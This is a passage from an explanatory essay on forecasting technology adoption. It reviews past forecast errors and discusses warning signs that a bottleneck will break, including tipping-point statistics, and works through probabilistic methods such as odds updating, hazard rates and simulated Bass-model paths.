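Vagueness is a particular problem for adoption forecasts, which are usually about how many people use something rather than whether it exists. Reviewers also have to leave out forecasts whose outcomes nobody measured. If those forecasts were less accurate than the rest, the published success rates are too high.

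### Expert panels on AI

Newer projects avoid several of these problems by asking many people the same precise questions and recording their probabilities. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), by Ezra Karger, Otto Kuusela and colleagues, also separates the question of how far AI's capabilities will advance from the question of what would happen to growth, employment and inequality if they did. People often combine these questions in public debates, but AI's economic effects depend on how widely people use it as well as on what it can do.

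Splitting a forecast into steps makes it easier to find the cause of an error. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of very capable AI by some date, and a 50% chance that firms would then adopt it widely. The chance of both is 10%. If wide adoption doesn't happen, the 10% forecast looks good, but the 50% estimate can be tested only if very capable AI arrives. Karger and colleagues found that experts strongly favoured targeted measures such as retraining, while the public also supported a job guarantee and a universal basic income.

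Forecasters were too cautious on some questions about AI's abilities that have already resolved. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked tournament participants when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters, who had done very well in earlier tournaments, gave it a 2.3% chance of happening by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. One surprising result cannot show that a probability was wrong, but the same forecasters also underestimated progress on several standard AI tests.

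The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025, also forecasts adoption. Its typical expert expected generative AI to assist about 18% of American work hours in 2030, up from 4.1% in November 2024. Growth at a constant percentage rate between these figures would give roughly 6% in mid-2026. The workers' survey recorded 6.3% in May and 5.3% in August, so it is not yet clear whether the forecast is on track. It could still prove far too low if adoption rises suddenly in 2029.

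So far, forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve but have been roughly right about how many firms would use it. The two results are hard to compare because the mathematics forecasts covered three years and firms' plans covered only six months. Even so, they suggest that accuracy in one kind of forecast shouldn't be taken as evidence of accuracy in the other. If firms are waiting for better AI, experts who underestimate its progress will also overestimate how long firms will wait.

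### How large the errors were

| Forecast | Expected | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms' AI plans, late 2025 | 20–22% of firms in spring 2026 | Just over 21% | About one point |
| Technology Futures, 1998 | 92 million US mobile users in 2000 | 109 million | 16% too low |
| AT&T, around 1981 | 0.9 million US mobile users in 2000 | 109 million | 121 times too low |
| IEA, 2018 | Solar additions falling to 90 gigawatts a year by 2035 | 593 gigawatts in 2024 | More than six times too low already |
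| Zimmer, 2016 | Most Lyft rides driverless by 2021 | Almost none in 2021 | At least five years too early |
| Hinton, 2016 | No need to train radiologists | 55% more radiologists at the Mayo Clinic | Wrong direction |

The largest numerical errors came from assuming that something already changing would stay constant. AT&T and Motorola underestimated how far phones and phone service would improve, and the IEA kept annual solar additions flat while costs fell. Such errors grow with time. A technology that grows by 30% a year becomes nearly 14 times as large in ten years, but a forecast that assumed no growth would be only about 12% too low after six months.

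Forecasters who predicted a break too early more often did so because they skipped a stage. Ford and Zimmer predicted a commercial service on the basis of a working prototype, and Hinton predicted the end of an occupation on the basis of a capability. More data on past adoption would not have helped them much, because hardly anyone had adopted the technology yet. They needed evidence about the work that remained between the demonstration and everyday use.

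None of the forecasts in the table correctly predicted both the date and the size of a break. The accurate ones covered short periods in which adoption continued much as before. Employers also forecast home working after the pandemic successfully, but only once the jump had taken place. A method's accuracy in normal years is therefore a poor guide to how it would perform in the year a bottleneck disappears.

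## Signs that a bottleneck is about to break, and how to use them in a forecast

Past adoption figures are little help in predicting when a bottleneck will disappear, so a forecaster needs evidence about the bottleneck itself. A sign is useful if it appears more often before a break than at other times. Suppose a sign appears before 60% of breaks, but also in 20% of comparable periods in which no break follows. It is then three times as likely to appear when a break is coming. This number, called the likelihood ratio, determines how much the sign should change the forecast.

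The evidence for most signs comes from a few historical cases, which are enough to explain how a sign works and how it can mislead, but too few to calculate its ratio.

### Prices, reliability and complements

If people adopt a technology as soon as it is worth its price to them, a forecaster can track how close the price is to the level at which many non-users would buy it. *Will It Ever Fly?*, a 1997 study by Golder and Tellis, examined when sales of new household products "took off", or suddenly rose, by over 400% on average. The 16 products launched after the Second World War took off an average of six years after launch, when the price had fallen to 63% of its original level but only 1.7% of potential buyers had the product. A model based mainly on price and the number of existing buyers predicted the takeoff one year ahead with an average error of 1.2 years. This was much better than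 a guess, but not accurate enough to reliably distinguish a takeoff next year from one the year after.

Falling prices can also mislead forecasters for years. Personal computers went on sale in 1974, and their average price fell by 20% a year until 1982, according to Bayus, Kang and Agarwal (2007), in *Creating Growth in New Markets*. The price had thus fallen to 64% of its original level by 1976, but sales did not take off until 1982. A forecaster who treated the 63% average as a rule would have predicted takeoff six years too early.

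Reliability works the same way if users need a minimum success rate, but the forecaster has to find out what that rate is. Driverless cars looked nearly ready in 2016 but still needed years of work.

Complements can give more warning because they take time to build. Sales of new electric cars in Britain rose abruptly in 2020, and many of the cars were on three-year leases. *Early opportunity signals of a tipping point* (Boulton, Buxton and Lenton, 2025) reports that when those leases ended, from March 2023, the cars reached the second-hand market, prices fell, and some three-year-old electric cars became as cheap as similar petrol cars. A forecaster who knew the length of the leases could have expected this more than two years ahead.

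The stock of complements is easy to misread, however. *Evidence of a cascading positive tipping point towards electric vehicles* (Mercure, Lam and colleagues, 2025) found that countries with many electric cars generally started with 0.5 to 1.5 public chargers per car and later settled at around 0.2. A falling ratio can therefore be a normal result of growth, even if it looks like a growing shortage. The number of chargers is also partly an effect of adoption, because chargers encourage people to buy electric cars and more electric cars encourage companies to install chargers. Complements can also be ready for years without the bottleneck breaking, as broadband and video calls were before 2020.

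### New sites and new firms

Firms often keep old sites running because they have already paid for them, as factory owners did with steam-powered plants. New sites can therefore show what most firms would choose if they started over.

Suppose 20% of an industry's sites use a new design, and firms replace 5% of all sites each year. If the new design's share of replacements jumps to 80%, its share of all sites rises by only three percentage points in the first year and reaches about 34% after five. The jump is visible immediately among replacements, years before most sites have changed. Similarly, electric cars made up 16.5% of new car sales in Britain in 2023, but only 5% of the cars in use.

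This sign would have helped forecast factory electrification, where new layouts spread through new buildings in the 1920s, but nobody collected the figures. The sign gives a false alarm if new sites differ from old ones. For example, firms may build new factories only where power is cheap, or only while a subsidy lasts.

The arrival of new firms is another possible sign, because they have no old procedures to protect. *The Market Evolution and Sales Takeoff of Product Innovations*, a 2002 study by Agarwal and Bayus, found that the entry of new manufacturers explained the timing of sales takeoffs better than falling prices did. It suggests that the first versions of a product are primitive and that newcomers improve it until more people want it. Chinese carmakers now supply 60% of the electric cars sold worldwide, according to newmobility.news.

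Agarwal, Bayus and Kang found that new entrants push prices down and that rapidly falling prices discourage entry. A forecaster who sees both more firms and lower prices should therefore not count them as separate evidence. These findings also suggest that Agarwal's earlier claim in MIT Sloan Management Review's *What Causes Markets To Take Off?*, that price itself is "unimportant" in causing takeoffs, was too strong.

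Firms often enter long before sales take off. As many as 233 companies were making cars at once during the industry's introductory period, from 1890 to 1908. The studies include only markets that eventually took off, so they can't show how often many firms enter a market that then fails. For AI, a forecaster should look at newcomers that use it as well as those that sell it. If accounting firms designed around AI win customers from established ones for several years, that is better evidence than a large number of AI start-ups, which may only reflect investors' optimism.

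### What current users do

Unofficial use is a sign that people want a technology but lack permission or a convenient way to get it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18% of American firms used AI in a business function, while workers used it for their tasks at 23% of firms. At least 5% of firms therefore had workers using AI without formal adoption. If rules are the main obstacle at such firms, use could rise within weeks of a rule change.

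The lead time is hard to estimate because it depends on the people who can change the rule. A workaround can also reduce the pressure for change. Farmers who shared a reaper with their neighbours had less reason to buy one, so a manufacturer who counted them all as future customers would have overestimated sales. Similarly, employees who secretly use AI to draft emails may not want to use it for anything more.

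How heavily early adopters use a technology suggests what others might do once their obstacles disappear. With computers, the high returns at large firms provided some warning, since they came several years before national productivity growth revived. But economists published most of that evidence only when the revival was starting, so in practice it gave forecasters almost no lead time.

Early adopters can also be a poor guide to everyone else. In the 1920s, wheat farmers relied heavily on tractors that were nearly useless for growing corn. The forecaster has to check whether other users face the same obstacle, or one that the early adopters never had.

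*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that firms that used AI in more business functions, and invested more in changing their operations, were more likely to report cutting jobs because of AI. Once it took these two factors into account, the number of tasks for which workers used AI made no significant difference. This is only a correlation, and few firms reported any job cuts, but it suggests that whether firms reorganise around AI is a more useful sign to watch than how often employees use a chatbot.

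### Set-up costs and the reasons people give

If every customer needs months of custom work, a technology can spread only as fast as suppliers can find engineers. Suppose a supplier's ten engineers set up 20 customers in one year and 100 the next. The work per customer has fallen from six months to about five weeks, so the supplier can add customers five times as fast without hiring anyone. Faster growth might follow within a year or two, as firms that were waiting sign contracts.

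The closest historical comparison is the move from mainframes to client-server systems, where switching became quicker over time but adoption still rose gradually. The computer-vision study by Svanberg and colleagues gives another reason for caution, since most of the work was still not worth automating after an 80% cut in engineering costs. Suppliers can also create false signs of a break by taking easy customers first or paying for the set-up themselves to win business. Engineers' hours for similar customers are therefore a better measure than the price the customer pays.

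Surveys of non-users can identify what is holding adoption back, and the 1922 study of tractors shows that they can do so years in advance. If many people name the same obstacle, removing it could have a large effect. If they later start naming a different one, that is probably the next bottleneck.

These answers are hard to compare over time because the group of non-users changes. Suppose 42 out of 100 non-users say that AI is too immature, and 30 of those 42 then adopt it. Only 12 of the remaining 70 non-users, or 17%, still give that reason. The share fell from 42% to 17% because of adoption that had already happened, so the fall isn't a sign of future adoption. Asking the same people again avoids this problem, but people may still give a respectable reason, such as data security, when they simply don't want to change.

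### Statistical warnings of a tipping point

Some researchers look for signs in adoption data that a bottleneck is about to break, without first identifying the bottleneck. They borrow methods from ecology and climate science, where a tipping point is a threshold beyond which a small change sets off a large, self-sustaining one. As a system approaches a tipping point, the forces that restore it after a disturbance weaken, so it recovers more slowly. Scientists call this critical slowing down.

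A simple equation describes this:

xₜ₊₁ = α × xₜ + random shock

Here x is the distance from normal, and α is the share of that distance that remains after one period. Suppose petrol becomes scarce and interest in electric cars rises by 10 points above normal. In monthly data, about 1 point will remain after three months if α is 0.5, but about 7 points if α is 0.9. The variance of x is proportional to 1 / (1 − α²), so it is nearly four times as large when α is 0.9. Researchers therefore check whether each value is becoming more similar to the previous one while the swings are also becoming larger.

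Boulton and colleagues applied this method to Auto Trader, a British car-selling website. They measured the daily share of advert views that went to electric cars between January 2018 and July 2023. Five events caused sudden spikes, including announcements of a future ban on new petrol cars, a fuel shortage and two jumps in fuel prices. Interest took more than six times as long to fall back after the June 2022 spike as after the November 2020 spike. Both statistical signs increased over the whole period. But when the researchers divided the cars by price, most of the increases were not statistically significant.

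The journal published the referees' doubts about the paper alongside replies from Boulton and colleagues. Lennart Baumgärtner pointed out that five events are too few to establish a trend, and that a single spike affects every two-year window that contains it. Gianluca Grimalda thought it would take "a big leap of faith" to predict a switch to electric cars from such evidence. Boulton and colleagues agreed that they could not test the trend across five events. Advert views also measure only curiosity, because people can look at a car without paying anything.

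Mercure and colleagues used monthly sales up to the start of 2020 to measure petrol and diesel cars' share of the market. They found both warning signs in China and in the combined figures for Germany, France and Britain, but no consistent sign in the United States. Petrol and diesel cars then lost market share abruptly in China and Europe but not in the United States, so the method gave the correct result in all three cases.

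That is encouraging but weak evidence. The researchers ended their data at the start of 2020 because they already knew the decline began then, which a forecaster in 2018 would not have known. The study is also not a fully independent check on the Auto Trader results, since Boulton, Buxton and Lenton worked on both. Policy changes may have caused some of the fluctuations in sales.

Adoption has continued to grow since then. According to newmobility.news, the International Energy Agency expects electric cars to make up 30% of new car sales worldwide in 2026, or 23 million cars. This fits the warning signs, but it also fits a forecast based on falling battery prices, with no theory of tipping points.

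The method's published results in other fields look better than they should. *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 229 papers that had applied such signals to real data. About 68% reported success, 3% reported failure, and the rest had mixed or inconclusive results. Dakos and colleagues warn that most studies looked for signals in hindsight, when researchers already knew a tipping point had occurred, and that journals prefer positive results.

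Studying only systems that tipped can also create false signals. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated systems that changed state purely by chance. Those that changed state showed common warning signals unusually often, even though nothing in them had weakened beforehand. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) adds that researchers can choose data, filters and thresholds that fit past tipping points accurately but fail on future ones.

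A fair test also has to count false alarms. In simulations for *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), methods that detected 90% of coming transitions also raised an alarm in about half of the cases without one (49% or 55%, depending on the method). The likelihood ratio is therefore only 1.6 to 1.8, even though the simulations were a best case. Such methods can do worse on real data, and *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) found no usable warning before honey bee colonies collapsed.

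Newer methods may reduce false alarms. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (2026) describes a method that warns only when the rise in variance is accelerating, as it should near a tipping point, rather than steady. The method produced few false positives in simulations, but that does not show how well it would work on technology markets.

We can't expect any such method to warn of a sudden shock from outside. India's wallet market could not have slowed down ahead of the decision about banknotes, because that decision was secret. Boulton and colleagues accept that a sudden worldwide ban on petrol cars might also leave no time for a signal. For now, these statistics are best used as a small addition to evidence about prices, supply and rules. *A method to identify positive tipping points to accelerate low-carbon transitions* begins with such evidence, using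 it to judge whether a similar market has tipped before and whether the forces that speed up change could overcome those that resist it, such as lobbying by established companies.

### Choosing a starting probability

Before using any sign, a forecaster needs a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. One source is Comin and Hobijn's adoption lags, the times between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. Studies of new products give much shorter waits. The table converts each wait into a constant hazard rate, and the third row uses the 15 products in Bayus and colleagues' list that went on sale after 1945.

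| Event | Typical wait | Hazard rate per year | Chance within five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars reach a country | 44 years for half of countries | 1.6% | 8% |
| Trucks reach a country | 35 years for half of countries | 2.0% | 9% |
| Sales of a new consumer or industrial product take off | 8 years for half of products | 8% | 35% |
| Sales of a new household product take off | 6 years on average | 17% | 60% |

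The choice of comparison can thus change the starting probability from 8% to 60%, more than most signs could.

First use of AI spread much faster than Comin and Hobijn's lags would suggest, because chatbots run on devices that people already own, whereas cars needed roads, fuel and repair shops in each new country. But the date of a country's first use of a technology is weak evidence of when firms there will reorganise around it. The long lags may be a better guide to uses of AI that need new machines, such as robots, than to office software.

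AI resembles the technologies with shorter waits in some ways, and two findings give reasons to expect a shorter wait for it. Golder and Tellis found that household products launched before the Second World War took 18 years to take off, three times as long as later ones. Woo and Magee found that products based on faster-improving technologies spread faster, although the relationship weakened at later stages. However, a takeoff at 1.7% of potential buyers differs from a break in how firms work, and American firms' use of AI passed that level years ago.

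The product studies also leave out products that never took off. Suppose half of all new products never take off, and the rest have a hazard rate of 17% a year. The chance of a takeoff within five years of launch is then 30%, compared with 60% if every product eventually took off. If nothing has happened after five years, the chance that the product will ever take off has fallen from 50% to 28%. A long wait is therefore some evidence that the bottleneck is permanent, and a forecast that assumes a constant hazard rate misses this.

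### A forecast with two paths

A hazard rate of 10% a year lies between these comparisons and is convenient for an example, but it is not an estimate for AI. At that rate, the chance of no break in the next five years is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance of a break is 41%.

Suppose a technology does 10% of the work in an industry today. In five years it will do 20% if the bottleneck holds and 60% if it breaks. The bottleneck is more likely to hold, so the median forecast is 20%.

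The forecaster then sees a sign that is three times likelier if a break is coming. Updating is easiest with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not:

odds before the sign = 0.41 / 0.59 = 0.69

odds after the sign = 0.69 × 3 = 2.08

chance of a break = 2.08 / (1 + 2.08) = 68%

The fast path is now more likely, so the median jumps from 20% to 60%, while the mean rises only from 36% to 47%. Neither summarizes the forecast well, because the median leaves out one path and the mean is an outcome neither path would produce.

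The median can also exaggerate small disagreements. Suppose one forecaster thinks the sign is 1.4 times as likely before a break as otherwise, and another thinks it is 1.5 times as likely. They put the chance of a break at 49% and 51%, but their median forecasts are 20% and 60%.

The absence of a sign should also change the forecast. If the sign appears before 60% of breaks and in 20% of other periods, it is absent before 40% of breaks and in 80% of other periods, so its absence halves the odds of a break and lowers the chance from 41% to 26%. A weaker sign changes the forecast less. With the likelihood ratios of 1.6 to 1.8 from the simulated tipping points, an alarm would raise the chance from 41% to between 53% and 56%.

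The result also depends on when the break happens. In the next table, adoption rises by two percentage points a year until a break occurs, and by 15 points a year starting in the year of the break. The sign is equally likely to appear whichever year the break occurs.

| Break occurs in | Share of work after five years | Chance before the sign | Chance after the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 85% | 10% | 16% |
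| Year 2 | 72% | 9% | 15% |
| Year 3 | 59% | 8% | 13% |
| Year 4 | 46% | 7% | 12% |
| Year 5 | 33% | 7% | 11% |
| Not within five years | 20% | 59% | 32% |

The median now rises from 20% to 46%, but the table is more useful than either number because different decisions depend on different parts of it. Suppose a training college can spend $1 million to prepare for a rapid change, and would lose $4 million if the change came and it was unprepared. It should prepare if the chance of a rapid change is above 25%. That chance is 41%, so preparing is already worthwhile, even though the median forecast is still the slow path. A company might instead be considering a new factory that would be profitable only if the technology did at least 70% of the work. The chance of that is 19% before the sign and 31% after it.

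### Several bottlenecks

If several bottlenecks are holding back a technology, the chance that all of them disappear depends on whether they would disappear independently or together. Suppose three bottlenecks each have a 41% chance of disappearing within five years. If they are independent, the chance that all three disappear is 0.41³, or about 7%. If a single event would remove all three, the chance is still 41%.

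| How the three bottlenecks are related | Chance that all disappear within five years |
|---|---|
| All independent | 7% |
| Two share a cause, one is independent | 17% |
| All share one cause | 41% |

The relationship also affects the expected date. A single bottleneck with a 10% chance of disappearing each year has an even chance of being gone within about seven years. Three independent bottlenecks, each with that same 10% chance, have an even chance of all being gone within about 15 years.

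Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether one advance would remove several bottlenecks at once. If better AI could connect software, learn a firm's procedures and check its own work, it would remove three. If firms also need a new liability law, which depends on politics, the middle row of the table is a closer fit. A forecaster who multiplies three probabilities assumes the bottlenecks are independent, and may greatly underestimate the chance that all three disappear.

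When one bottleneck disappears, a forecaster can learn how it is related to the others. If the three are independent, the chance that the other two will both disappear within five years stays at 17%, so the chance that all three go rises from 7% to 17%. If they share a cause, the other two should disappear at about the same time as the first. If they don't, the forecaster should stop treating the three as a single bottleneck.

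Sometimes a technology needs only one of several solutions. Drivers, for example, might be able to charge an electric car at home, at work or on the street. If each of three independent solutions has a 41% chance of arriving, the chance that at least one does is 79%. So the forecaster has to ask whether users need all the missing pieces or only one.

Signs can also share a cause. Two independent signs, each three times as likely when a break is coming as when it isn't, would raise the chance of a break from 41% to 86%. But if fewer non-users complain about cost because set-up costs have fallen, the second sign adds little, and the chance should stay close to the 68% that one sign alone would give.

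### Simulating many adoption paths

A table becomes impractical once the speed, the ceiling and several break dates are all uncertain. A computer can instead simulate thousands of possible futures and count how often each outcome occurs. *Predicting future insurance markets* (Maier and Scherer, 2026) does this with a Bayesian version of the Bass model. They designed it for insurers, who need to know how many customers will switch to electric cars, and tested it on privately owned cars in Germany.

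The method starts with a range of plausible values for the innovation coefficient p, the imitation coefficient q, the market size m and the amount of random variation σ. These come from similar products or from experts. As sales figures arrive, the method gives more weight to combinations that fit them. It then draws one combination for each future path and adds random variation:

X(t) = N(t) + σ × n(t) × W(t)

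Here N(t) is the total number of adopters on the smooth Bass curve, n(t) is the rate of new adoption, W(t) is a random walk, and X(t) is the simulated total. Random variation is therefore largest when adoption is fastest, and small at the beginning and end.

This separates uncertainty about which curve is right from uncertainty about how far sales may differ from even the right curve. The first is especially important early on, when a large market and a small one can produce nearly the same sales. A single fitted curve can represent only one of these markets, but the simulation can include both until the data favour one. Its early results depend heavily on the starting ranges, however. If the experts all believe the market is small, the simulation will contain few paths with a large one.

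Each path in this model keeps the same market size throughout, so the model can't represent a break that enlarges the market. But Maier and Scherer built it from parts that other researchers can replace. A forecaster could draw a break date for each path and give the path a larger market or stronger imitation from then on. With a hazard rate of 10% a year, about 5,900 of 10,000 paths would have no break within five years. If there were several bottlenecks, the forecaster would draw separate dates for independent ones and a single date for those with a common cause.

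The hazard rate can also vary from year to year. Suppose a law is the main obstacle, and parliament will vote on it in year three. The forecaster might put the chance of a break at 40% that year and 2% in each other year. The chance over five years is then 45%, close to the 41% from a constant 10%, but most of that chance falls in year three. An employer could wait for the vote before paying for training, which would be a worse plan if the break were as likely to come next year as in year three.
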